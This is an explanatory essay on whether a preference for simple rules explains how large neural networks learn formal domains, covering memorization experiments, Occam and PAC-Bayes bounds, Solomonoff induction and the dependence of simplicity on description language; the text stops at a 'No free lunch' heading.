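# Does a preference for simplicity explain how large learning systems capture the structure of formal domains?

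## The argument and its assumptions

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training consists of giving the network examples, measuring how far its answers are from the right ones, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error, usually by stochastic gradient descent. Large networks have learned to do arithmetic, play board games, write code and prove theorems, although nobody programmed the procedure for addition or the strategy of chess into them. One explanation is that training favours simple rules. If many rules fit the examples, training tends to settle on the simplest of them, and the true rule is simple, then a network with enough data and computing power should learn the true rule. This is a version of Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations should be preferred.

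The explanation addresses a real difficulty, which is that many rules fit any finite list of examples. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits "double the position", which gives 10 next, but it also fits 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4), which gives 34. A network with millions of weights can express both rules, and it can also store the examples one by one. Yet large networks often finish training with a rule that works on inputs that were not in the training data.

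### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) studied this difficulty experimentally in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. They trained each of several networks twice, once with the true labels and once with a randomly chosen label for every training image, so that a frog might be labeled an airplane. The training procedure and its settings stayed the same.

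| Network | Weights | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (an image network) | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | random | 100% | 10.48% |

Random labels have no pattern to learn, so test accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. Surprisingly, the networks still memorized all 50,000 random training labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

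Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can memorize any labelling of n inputs with d numbers each. Their construction maps each input to a different single number and sets a threshold just below each of these numbers. That leaves n equations in n unknown weights, which can be solved one after another. For the CIFAR-10 images in their experiment, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the formula gives 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

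These results are a problem for statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of learning from samples. The theory guarantees a small gap between training and test accuracy when the learner's family of rules has low capacity, meaning that it can fit only a few of the possible labellings. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, the philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why the experiment rules out the possibility that training reaches only a small part of what a large network can express: if it did, the training error on random labels would have been high, and it was not. The theory therefore gives no useful guarantee for this network, which still does well on real photographs.

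The usual methods of discouraging memorization improve accuracy, but they don't account for most of it either. Practitioners often crop the training images at random or penalize large weights. The small Inception network reached 89.05% accuracy on the test images with both methods and 85.75% with neither.

Something other than fit to the data must therefore select the rule, and the experiment does not show what. The two networks in the table have nearly the same number of weights, were trained on the same images and fitted them perfectly, yet the Inception network scores 86% on new images and the other scores 52%. The Inception network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, which suits photographs. Whatever selects the rule differs from one design to the next, and this is a problem for any account in which all large networks share one general preference for simplicity.

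### Terms

An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner choose one hypothesis over others that fit the training data equally well. A person who hears "2, 4, 6, 8" and says "10" has an inductive bias. Saying that a network "chooses" or "prefers" a hypothesis means only that training tends to end at one kind of rule rather than another. A *simplicity bias* is an inductive bias towards hypotheses with short descriptions, like that of a doctor who attributes a fever, a cough and aching muscles to one flu rather than three separate ailments. *Description length* is the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis down in a fixed code, and the ranking of hypotheses can depend on the code. *Kolmogorov complexity*, the best-known version, is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object on a chosen universal computer.

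The *target function* is the rule that assigns the right answer to each input. Learning it can mean two importantly different things. *Generalization* is accuracy on new inputs from the same source as the training data. For example, a learner driver practises on the official question bank and passes a test with other questions from that bank. *Structure recovery* means learning the rule itself, so that answers stay right on inputs unlike those in training. A child who has practised only two-digit sums and then adds two seven-digit numbers correctly has recovered the structure of addition. The opposite is a *shortcut*, a rule that fits the training data and is easier to learn than the target function, but fails elsewhere. A pupil uses a shortcut when they choose the longest option on a test because it was always right in the practice quiz.

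A *formal domain* has explicit rules and a mechanical test of whether an answer is right. Sudoku is one, since anyone can check a finished grid without knowing how the solver filled it in. A *verifier* is a procedure that does this checking, such as a proof checker or a software test suite. In an *open-ended problem*, such as what a town should do with an empty lot, the goal, the set of possible answers or the standard of success is not fixed in advance.

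### Five premises

Written out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The target function has a short description.
2. The learner prefers hypotheses with short descriptions, in the same descriptive language in which the target is short.
3. The training data rule out the rivals that are simple but wrong.
4. The available computation can find the target.
5. Success is measured by a fixed and correct standard.

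If the target takes L bits to write down, the preference for short descriptions ranks it ahead of every longer hypothesis that fits the data, including a lookup table of the examples. Only hypotheses of L bits or fewer can compete with it. A binary code allows at most 2^(L+1) − 1 of these, so data can in principle eliminate the wrong ones. The argument also needs the premise about computation, because ranking the target first doesn't help unless training finds it. The last premise, that the training labels and scoring are correct, is needed because otherwise even a perfect learner would recover the wrong rule.

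For example, there are 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99, with 199 possible answers, so a table of all the answers takes about 76,000 bits. The schoolbook procedure fits in a few lines of code, so a learner that prefers short programs should favor the procedure over the table. But if none of the training sums involves a carry, "add each column and never carry" fits every example and is shorter than the true procedure, yet it gives 32 for 17 + 25 instead of 42. Because the data don't rule out this simpler rule, a stronger simplicity bias makes the mistake more likely.

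If the test sums also never involve a carry, the wrong rule scores 100% and the test doesn't reveal that mistake. The premise about data must therefore be much stronger for structure recovery than for generalization, because the examples must distinguish the target from rival rules that agree with it in all the usual cases.

The other premises can fail too. No short rule links people's names to their phone numbers. The combination of a safe is short, but wrong guesses provide no information about it, so a search may never find it. Judges awarding a prize for the best wedding speech have no standard they could write down beforehand. Random labels break the first premise, as phone numbers do, so the argument predicts what Zhang and colleagues saw when they trained networks on such labels. The networks memorized the training images' labels and did no better than chance on new images.

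Together, the premises would be enough for success if the preference for simplicity is strong enough to decide the outcome. None of them is necessary. A network may do well on a task whose rule is long and messy because it has a bias that happens to suit the task, or because it has seen most of the cases. If a premise fails, the network may still succeed, but this argument no longer explains why.

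### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made this argument in talks. In its ideal form, the shortest program that accounts for the data also gives the best predictions. Searching through all programs is infeasible, so he proposes small circuits as a practical substitute, since training can find circuits inside a network. He has also made the argument in terms of compression. A system that predicts its data well can compress them, and to compress them well it must use whatever regularities they contain. This is a strong version of the argument because he presents good prediction as nearly a mathematical consequence of finding short descriptions. However, the mathematics applies to Solomonoff induction, an ideal learner that no computer can run.

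Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, developed a looser version after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that could do some arithmetic and translation without being trained specifically for either. On this account, a large network contains a huge number of sub-models. Many of them overfit the data, but they average out, leaving a preference for simple solutions. Branwen argues that this does not help a small network with little data, because memorized fragments and surface cues are quickest to learn.

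Branwen also uses the example of addition, and estimates that a network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that the general procedure would take up in its weights. On a small dataset, then, a table of stored sums is the simpler hypothesis. But the table grows with each new sum, while the procedure stays the same size. If the procedure takes K bits and each stored sum takes c bits, the procedure is simpler once the data contain more than K/c different sums. That point comes after perhaps a few hundred sums in an ordinary programming language, but after tens of thousands in a network if that estimate is right. The amount of data the argument needs therefore depends on the language used to measure the length of hypotheses.

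The essay gives a reason to expect that a model can learn deep rules from enormous quantities of text, but it also shows how little those rules improve prediction. A model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" after a name gains less than 0.02 bits per character over a model that guesses. Getting finer points of logic and consistency right gains far less. A shallow rule can therefore predict nearly all text nearly as well as a deep one, and only very long training on very varied data will distinguish them.

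Branwen is confident about the outcome (with enough data and computation, "it's going to happen") but much less confident about the mechanism, which the essay offers as a suggestion on heavily debated questions. The essay also lists ways the approach could have failed. Training might have needed more text than exists, networks of impossible size, or an entirely different design, or the network might have kept absorbing facts without ever reaching anything more abstract. These doubts concern the data, the computation and the match between learner and target, which are three of the five premises. Branwen answers that GPT-3 worked, which is evidence that the obstacles could be overcome for some abilities, but not much evidence about whether simplicity is what overcame them.

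A more specific version, the *program-synthesis hypothesis*, holds that deep learning works because training amounts to a feasible search for simple programs that explain the data. A program here is a computation built from small, reusable steps that each handle only a few inputs. The hypothesis has followers at the large AI companies and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, but it is not the common view in machine learning. Its proponents say it resolves three puzzles.

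Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in 1989 that any method in a broad class needs on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters to approximate every function with d inputs and smoothness r to within an error ε. With r = 1 and an error of 0.1, two inputs require about a hundred parameters and ten inputs require about ten billion. Networks can handle images, which have thousands of inputs, so the functions they learn cannot be arbitrary. If a function has an efficient program, a network of manageable size can compute it. This is a good reason to believe that real tasks have structure, and it supports the premise that the target has some compact description, but it does not show which functions training favors.

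The generalization puzzle includes both the problem that Zhang and colleagues raised and the later finding that networks tend to improve as they grow far beyond the size needed to memorize their data. If training favors the simplest program that fits the data, extra capacity does no harm and may make a better program available. It would also explain why the same network can learn to label real photographs but only memorize random labels, since a fairly simple program can produce the real labels and none can produce the random ones. This explanation fits the findings, but so would any other bias that happened to suit photographs.

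The last puzzle is convergence. Networks with different starting weights, or even different designs, often develop internal representations that a simple linear transformation can map onto each other. Vision networks also develop edge detectors that resemble those in the visual cortex of primates. According to the hypothesis, this happens because few good programs exist and different searches find the same ones. Shared training data and a shared training method could also produce some of this agreement.

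Evidence from inside networks shows that training *can* produce such step-by-step solutions, and that in some well-studied cases, including modular addition, they appeared along with generalization. Proponents concede that the evidence does not establish that this always happens, that there is a consistent bias towards simplicity, or why gradient descent would find such solutions efficiently. They also concede that there is no agreed definition of a "program" for a network, because its weights vary continuously and one computation can shade into another. The hypothesis is for now a research programme with some striking examples in its favour.

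Academic versions of the argument differ mainly in what they call simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Wilson and Mingard et al. attribute to neural networks a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity, and that Belkin says training should pick the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly. Evidence for one of these biases is not automatically evidence for the other, because a smooth function need not have a short program and a short program can compute a function that isn't smooth.

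### Existence, benefit and explanation

Discussions of the argument often merge three claims: that networks have a simplicity bias, that this bias helps them learn the right rule, and that it is the main reason they learn it. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

Whether the simplicity bias exists has to be measured. Researchers have to choose a language for describing functions, look at which functions networks compute, and check whether those with short descriptions turn up more often than they would without the bias. The random-label experiment shows that some inductive bias is at work, but it does not make this measurement. Zhang and colleagues themselves wrote that the field had yet to find "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple".

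Whether the bias helps depends on the task as well as the network. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that the inference from simplicity to accuracy on new data usually relies on the word "simplicity" itself. Classical theory has a theorem that ties the low capacity of a *family* of rules to a small gap between training and test accuracy. Newer accounts use the word for a property of a *single* rule, such as smoothness or a short program, and appeal to Occam's razor, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for single rules. Zhang and colleagues found an early example of the problem in linear models. Gradient descent that starts from zero settles on the solution with the smallest norm, roughly the smallest weights overall, which seems like a natural kind of simplicity. On a set of handwritten digits, this solution had a norm of about 220 and an error of 1.2%. After they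 put the images through a standard filter, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%, so the solution that was more complex by this measure was also more accurate.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider a few explanations for why a preference for simplicity would work: the world is simple, people collect and arrange data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, or simplicity helps in particular domains for reasons specific to each. They find the appeal to a simple world too general to explain much. For formal domains, the domain-specific explanation looks promising, since people wrote the rules of chess and the axioms of arithmetic and kept them short enough to teach. But it accounts more securely for how a system could learn the rules than for how it could become skilled at using them. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but no computer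 can work out that move from the rules alone.

The claim that the bias is the main explanation is the hardest of the three to support. The bias would have to account for more of the success than the quantity of data, the design of the network, the computation spent on each answer, and the verifier where there is one. In the table above, changing the design while holding the data and the approximate size fixed changed test accuracy by 33 percentage points. A defender can reply that a good design is one in which the right rule is short. This may well be true, but then much of the credit goes to the people who chose the design. The issue is sharper with verifiers, because a system that generates a million candidate proofs and keeps the ones that pass the checker can succeed with a rather weak preference for the right answer.

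## What the theorems guarantee for short rules

Few rules are short, so examples can eliminate the short ones that are wrong. Several theorems make this counting argument exact by giving a sufficient number of examples and a limit on the error that can remain. These theorems have conditions that a neural network trained in the usual way may not meet.

### The Occam bound

Suppose a learner receives m examples, drawn independently from one source and correctly labeled, and picks a rule that fits them all. A rule's *error* is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source. The Occam bound limits this error, and its proof takes three steps.

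Before seeing any data, we must fix a code that gives every rule a string of bits as its name. No name may be the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each name ends. In such a *prefix-free* code, short names are scarce. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and write the results as bits, the sequence starts with a given name of K bits with probability 2^(−K). It can't start with two different names, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 across all the rules. This is the Kraft inequality. Making a code prefix-free lengthens its names only slightly. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) gives a construction that lengthens a name of L bits to L + 2 log₂ L + 1 bits, so 200 bits become 217.

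The next step is to bound the chance that a bad rule, one with error above ε, fits every example. Such a rule fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If ε is 1%, a bad rule has less than a 37% chance of fitting all of 100 examples and less than a 0.005% chance of fitting all of 1,000.

That is the chance for one rule, but the learner chooses among many, and some bad rules may fit by luck. The last step is therefore to sum over the rules. The chance that at least one bad rule survives is no larger than the sum of their separate chances. Let δ be the total risk of failure that the learner accepts, and allow each rule of K bits a share δ × 2^(−K) of it. By the Kraft inequality, the shares add up to at most δ. A bad rule stays within its share if e^(−εm) ≤ δ × 2^(−K), and taking logarithms gives

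m ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

So, with probability at least 1 − δ, any rule of K bits that fits this many examples has an error of at most ε. A simpler version in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses the number of rules on a finite list instead of the length of each rule's description. According to the essay, the result "comes closer than one might have thought possible to a mathematical justification" of Occam's razor.

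For a rule of 200 bits, with ε and δ both at 0.01, the top of the fraction is 138.6 + 4.6, and the learner needs about 14,300 examples. This is enough even though there are about 1.6 × 10^60 strings of 200 bits, because each new example cuts the expected number of surviving bad rules by at least 1%, and repeated cuts shrink even a huge number quickly. Each extra bit in the rule requires about 69 more examples. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% requires only about 920 more in total.

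An arbitrary function from 20 input bits to one output bit has 2^20 possible inputs, so its table has 1,048,576 bits. The formula gives about 72.7 million examples for it, 69 times the number of inputs. A learner that memorized the examples would need far fewer. If all inputs are equally likely, about 4.1 million random draws leave so few inputs unseen that guessing on those gives an error of 1%. The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, which can be much higher than the number needed. It is useless for the table, but for the 200-bit rule it guarantees 99% accuracy after the learner has seen less than 1.4% of the inputs.

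The bound changes if the rule makes some mistakes on the training examples. A version in *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* limits the error to the training error plus the square root of (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m. The square root makes a large difference:

| Length of the rule | Examples for 1% error, if the rule fits them all | Examples for a gap of 1 percentage point between training error and true error, if it does not |
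|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,850 | 92,000 |
| 200 bits | 14,300 | 716,000 |
| 2,000 bits | 139,000 | 7.0 million |
| 1,048,576 bits | 72.7 million | 3.6 billion |

At this accuracy, the guarantee requires one-fiftieth as many examples when a rule fits them all perfectly. This favours formal domains, where a correct rule can fit every example, over domains with noisy labels, where even the best available rule makes mistakes.

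### Why the code has to come first

The proof uses only one property of a rule, the length of its name. A code could give a huge, patternless table a one-bit name, and if that table fit the data, the bound would hold for it with K = 1. But the code must be chosen before the data are seen, because otherwise any rule that fits could be given a short name.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example. An unknown function maps the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. The rule "f(x) = x" fits and gives f(0) = 0. The rule "f(x) = the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19" also fits, but gives f(0) = 9. Each belongs to a family of 361 rules, so the number of rules gives no reason to prefer either one. The cubic rule's family looks contrived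 because its leading terms came from the three observations. If someone had chosen that family before seeing the observations, the same guarantee would apply to it.

This explains how the Occam bound fits with the view of Sterkenburg and colleagues that no theorem links the simplicity of a *single* rule to its accuracy. Although the bound seems to be such a theorem because it gives each rule its own guarantee, the guarantee comes from the small size of a group of rules. A rule with a short name belongs to a small group that the code singled out in advance, so the shortness is not a property of the rule alone. The bound does not settle which code to use.

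### Solomonoff induction

The Occam bound requires independent examples, but the words of a text and the moves of a game depend on what came before. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that does not require independence. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains the method and criticizes the claims made for it.

The learner sees a sequence of bits one at a time and assigns probabilities to 0 and 1 before seeing each bit. Its *log loss* on a bit is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the value that came up. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, about 3.3 bits if it was 1/10, and zero if it was 1. The losses over a sequence add up to −log₂ of the probability that the learner assigned to the whole sequence.

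Solomonoff proposed treating every program as a predictor and averaging all their predictions. A program of K bits starts with weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. After each observation, the learner multiplies every program's weight by the probability that program gave to the observed bit. Suppose a 3-bit program always gives each outcome a probability of 50%, and a 5-bit program always predicts a 1 with certainty. The 3-bit program starts with four times the weight of the 5-bit program. If the sequence begins 1, 1, the two weights become equal, and after ten more ones the 5-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of the 3-bit program. If a 0 then appears, the 5-bit program's weight falls to zero and stays there.

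The guarantee has a short proof. The probability that the mixture assigns to a sequence is a sum of nonnegative terms, one for each program. It is therefore at least as large as any single program's term, w × p, where w is the program's starting weight and p is the probability it assigns to the sequence. Taking −log₂ of both sides shows that the mixture's total loss is at most the program's total loss plus −log₂ w. For a 200-bit program, this extra loss is at most 200 bits over a sequence of any length.

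If the 200-bit program predicts the sequence perfectly, the mixture's total loss is at most 200 bits, even over a billion observations. The mixture can give the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 200 times, since each time adds at least one bit of loss. It can give the correct bit a probability below 99% at most about 13,800 times. This is close to the 14,300 examples in the Occam bound because both numbers come mainly from K ln 2 divided by 0.01.

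The guarantee holds for every sequence, even one chosen by an adversary, but it only compares the mixture with individual programs. If no program predicts the sequence well, the mixture may do badly too. A related theorem covers sequences from a random source that a program can simulate. The mixture's expected loss then exceeds that of the best possible predictor by at most about the length of the source's program. Ebtekar and colleagues think this theorem is weaker than it looks, since nobody can be sure that the source has a short program.

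Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity plays any role in this proof. The proof needs every program to have some positive weight, but the weights need not depend on length. Long programs could start with more weight than short ones, up to any given length, and the mixture would still eventually predict as well as every program. The weights only determine which sequences it learns quickly. The theorem thus shows that a learner that prefers short programs does well if a short program predicts the data, but it gives no reason to expect that one does.

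Ebtekar and colleagues accept that success is not guaranteed but argue that nobody could do much better. They prove that a rival predictor can beat the mixture only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data. A program containing next year's sports results would easily beat the mixture at predicting them, but no one can write that program today. Adding a million random bits to a rival's code would make it longer without improving its predictions. This is a good reason to treat Solomonoff induction as a standard of comparison, but it does not show that any real system comes close to it.

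### What a computer can run

A mixture over a finite list of programs is computable if every program on the list always gives an answer, but requiring this of every program causes problems. The limit on extra loss, called the regret bound, also holds for such a mixture.

No computable predictor can do well on all computable sequences. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument for this in 1963, and Sterkenburg gives a simple version. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. That program predicts the sequence perfectly, while the predictor has a loss of at least one bit at every step. The predictor's extra loss on this computable sequence therefore grows without limit.

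Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's method rigorous around 1970 by allowing programs that may stop producing output. A computer can list all of these programs and run them in parallel, steadily raising its estimate of a sequence's probability toward the true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and the ratio of two rising estimates can go up or down. The predictions converge to the true values, but the computer can never determine how close they are.

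A practical version would divide a fixed amount of computing time among the programs, giving shorter ones a larger share. Ebtekar and colleagues note that this competes well with every program that is both short and fast, but the overhead in running time grows exponentially with the program's length. For a 200-bit program, the overhead would be a factor of around 10^60, so a good learner needs a faster way to search.

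The guarantee also depends on log loss, which penalizes a wrong prediction less when it was less confident. If the mixture has to name the next bit outright and is scored by its number of mistakes, an adversary can always choose the opposite bit, so the mixture is wrong every time. One of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time on the same sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that no computable source would be expected to produce such a sequence. Still, a bound of 200 bits on the extra loss does not limit the number of extra mistakes to 200.

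### PAC-Bayes bounds

A network's weights are numbers with many digits, and writing all of them down takes an enormous number of bits. Often, though, slightly different weights would do just as well. PAC-Bayes bounds take advantage of this by giving a guarantee for a whole spread of hypotheses. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct": the bound holds with high probability, and it allows a small error.)

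The analyst fixes a distribution P over hypotheses before seeing the data. After training, the learner has a distribution Q, and it answers each question with a hypothesis drawn at random from Q. The price of moving from P to Q is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over hypotheses h drawn from Q. David McAllester proved early bounds of this kind in the late 1990s, and Andreas Maurer tightened them in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*. When every hypothesis in the spread fits all m examples, Maurer's theorem implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error is at most

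(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln(2√m)) / m.

If Q puts everything on one 200-bit rule, KL is 200 ln 2 and the result is nearly the Occam bound, with a small extra term that raises the requirement from 14,300 to about 14,800 examples. If instead 2^50 different 200-bit rules all fit and Q is spread evenly over them, KL is only 150 ln 2 and about 11,300 examples are enough. The learner saves 50 bits because it doesn't need to specify *which* of these rules it uses. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, similarly describe KL as the message length needed to send someone a random hypothesis from Q when P determines the code.

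People often call P the prior and Q the posterior, as in Bayesian statistics, but the terms imply less here. According to *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020), the learning algorithm need not use P, and Q can be any distribution. The bound therefore applies even to a network trained without an explicit preference for simplicity, as long as the trained network has a short description under P.

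One choice of P gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity in a prefix-free code. Nobody can compute K in general, so *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) instead uses the length of any program that reproduces the hypothesis. A compressed file can't be shorter than the shortest such program, so the bound is still valid but looser. Researchers have used this approach to compute guarantees for real networks, including language models.

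### The shortest network for data from a short program

These theorems apply to rules of any kind. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, prove one for neural networks. They show that if a short program produced the labels, the network with the shortest description among those that fit the data will usually be right on new inputs.

They begin with a small programming language for non-negative whole numbers, with loops, simple if-statements, addition and comparisons. In this language, a test for whether n is prime takes 11 statements and 9 variables. The test multiplies every pair of numbers from 2 to n, using repeated addition, and checks whether the product is n.

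They then translate each program into a network. Every variable becomes a node, and an ordinary statement becomes one or two layers. A loop becomes a block of layers copied many times, with a switch that makes any surplus copies do nothing. Because the copies are identical, a description can include the block once and give the number of repetitions. For a program with L statements and V variables whose values never exceed B, the network's description length is at most a constant times L³V² ln B.

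The rest of the proof resembles the Occam bound. The number of networks with descriptions up to a given length is at most exponential in that length. The translated program is one of these networks, and so is the shortest network that fits the data, because it can't be longer than the translated program. Two networks that disagree on a fraction ε of inputs agree on all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Summing this over all pairs shows that the shortest network probably agrees with the program on nearly all inputs. Its average error is at most C × L³V² ln B / m, where C is a fixed constant.

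In the prime-number example, the inputs are random numbers from 1 to N, and B is N². With m examples, the error is then at most a constant times (ln N)/m, so going from six-digit to twelve-digit numbers only doubles the number of examples needed for the same error bound. A low error alone is not impressive here because primes are scarce. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a network that always answers "not prime" is wrong only 7.8% of the time when N is a million. For large N, that network's error rate is roughly 1/ln N. To guarantee a clearly lower error, m has to be much larger than (ln N)².

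The constants weaken this result considerably. L³V² is 107,811 for the prime test, and Chatterjee and Sudijono do not give a value for C. If C were 1 and N were a million, the guaranteed error would fall below 100% only after about three million examples, three times the number of possible inputs. With the same C and N = 10^12, about 600 million examples, less than a thousandth of the possible inputs, would guarantee an error of 1%. The theorem shows how the number of examples needed grows, but it is much less informative about problems of ordinary size.

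A network with a short description can also be enormous. The prime test has three nested loops, and the translation copies each loop's block B + 1 times. For numbers up to a million, this produces roughly 10^36 layers, far too many to build or train. The description stays short only because "repeat 10^12 times" takes few symbols.

Chatterjee and Sudijono also consider training data in which a fraction ρ of the labels is wrong. The shortest network that fits the data has to store each wrong label as an exception, which lengthens its description. The guaranteed upper bound on its error then stays above ρ however many examples there are.

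### What the guarantees require

The Occam bound, the PAC-Bayes bound and the network theorem all assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples. They guarantee generalization, but not that a learner will recover the structure of the domain. For example, the no-carry rule for addition satisfies the Occam bound on a source that never produces a carry. Similarly, Chatterjee and Sudijono note that if every number in the training data were composite, the shortest network would always output "not prime". They also say that their results do not cover inputs longer than those in training.

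Solomonoff induction has no separate test set, so it handles a change in the inputs differently. Suppose that sums with a carry first appear after a million sums without one. The mixture may get some of them wrong, but if a 200-bit program predicts the whole sequence, these mistakes count towards the same 200-bit bound. This limits the total error the learner makes while learning to carry, but doesn't guarantee that it can carry before it sees an example.

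All of these results also require the learner to end up with a rule that has a short description, and whether a trained network has one is an empirical matter. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment has 1,649,402 weights, which take up about 53 million bits when stored at 32 bits each. With 50,000 training images, the Occam bound on its error is then about 73,000%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%. To bring the bound below 100%, the network would need a description shorter than about 72,000 bits, or one bit for every 23 weights. To guarantee the 14% error that Zhang and colleagues measured, it would need a description of about 10,000 bits.

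If such a description exists, the bound can distinguish that network from one that memorized random labels, which a theory based only on the number of weights can't do. Recording random labels in ten classes for 50,000 images takes about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them can't usually have a shorter description. The bound therefore correctly gives no guarantee for the network that memorized them.

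Yang and colleagues note that earlier work left open how to measure the description length of a trained network, and they propose an indirect method. A sender transmits the labels of a set of images to a receiver in batches. Both train the same network on the labels sent so far and use it to encode and decode the next batch. Early batches take more bits because the network has had few labels to learn from. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to encode all the labels with the finished network, measures how much the network had to learn. They prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected value of this difference is at least the description length of the final weights, in a code based on the networks that the training procedure tends to produce. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the measure's correlation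 with the gap between training and test performance was 0.9 or higher. This supports a link between description length and generalization, but it does not establish that the short description *causes* the good performance.

These theorems don't explain why training would find a short rule. Chatterjee and Sudijono say that their result offers no way to find the shortest network except brute-force search, and that it doesn't cover networks trained by gradient descent.

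## Simple in which language?

The Occam bound holds for any code fixed before seeing the data, so it does not determine which code to use. The choice matters because a rule can be short in one language and extremely long in another.

### One rule in two languages

One rule for a row of 20 light switches is "answer yes if an odd number of switches are on". A programming language with loops can express this in about one line: start with "no", and change the answer once for each switch that is on. Another language might only be able to list the settings that get a yes, with entries such as "switch 1 on, switch 4 off". An entry that left out a switch would cover some rows with an odd number on and some with an even number, so every entry has to mention all 20. Half of the 2^20 possible rows have an odd number on, so the list needs 524,288 entries, or more than ten million bits at one bit per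 switch.

A preference for short descriptions has opposite effects in the two languages. After 1,000 examples, a learner could list the 500 or so rows that got a yes. In the list language, that list is about a thousand times shorter than the true rule, so a learner that prefers short descriptions will memorize the examples. In the loop language, the true rule is much shorter than the list of examples, so the same preference favours the true rule.

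Allowing only universal languages, which can express any computation, would rule out the list language but wouldn't solve the problem. We can change an ordinary programming language so that the single bit 0 is a complete program that prints one particular patternless table of a million bits, while a 1 followed by an ordinary program runs that program. The new language can still express any computation, with ordinary programs only one bit longer, but the patternless table is now one of the simplest objects in it.

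Probability distributions give the same freedom. A code can give an object of probability p a name of about log₂(1/p) bits, so the most probable objects get the shortest names. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that any preference a learner might have is a preference for simplicity in some language. The claim that networks prefer simple functions is therefore empty unless it specifies the language.

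### The invariance theorem

The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity is that the choice between universal languages matters only up to a constant. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x in a universal language A, and K_B(x) the length of the shortest one in a universal language B. By the invariance theorem, there is a number c, which depends on A and B but not on x, such that

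|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs in another. If we put an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of the shortest B program for x, we get an A program for x. So K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with the languages swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. For the modified language above, c is about a million bits, because an interpreter written in the ordinary language has to contain the table.

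Suppose the interpreter takes only 10,000 bits, or 1,250 characters of code. For ten million binary observations, the description lengths in the two languages can then differ by at most 0.001 bits per observation, which hardly matters. For 1,000 observations, the theorem allows a difference of 10 bits per observation. That is no restriction, because writing out the observations directly takes one bit each. The same 1,000 observations can be about as simple as possible in one language and incompressible in the other.

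The choice of language can easily determine what a learner predicts. A rule that predicts every observation with certainty gains one bit per observation on a rule that treats them all as coin tosses, so after 1,000 observations it has gained 1,000 bits. If the language gives the coin-toss rule a head start of 10,000 bits, that rule is still 9,000 bits ahead, and the perfect rule needs another 9,000 observations to catch up. When two rules fit all the observations perfectly and disagree only about the next one, the language alone determines which rule the learner prefers. In the Occam bound, making the true rule 10,000 bits longer adds about 693,000 to the number of examples that guarantee an error of at most 1%.

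Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two languages and let the data grow, their description lengths per observation converge, but if we choose the languages after fixing the data, the lengths can differ by as much as we like. Even when the description lengths per observation converge, the predictions may not. For any two versions of Solomonoff's predictor, there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree.

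A defender can reply that large models see far more than 1,000 observations. The reply is good when many of the rules in the data are short in the same language, because the length of one interpreter is then spread over all of them. A rule that is short only in a language of its own needs a separate interpreter, and only the examples relevant to that rule help offset the added length.

### No free lunch

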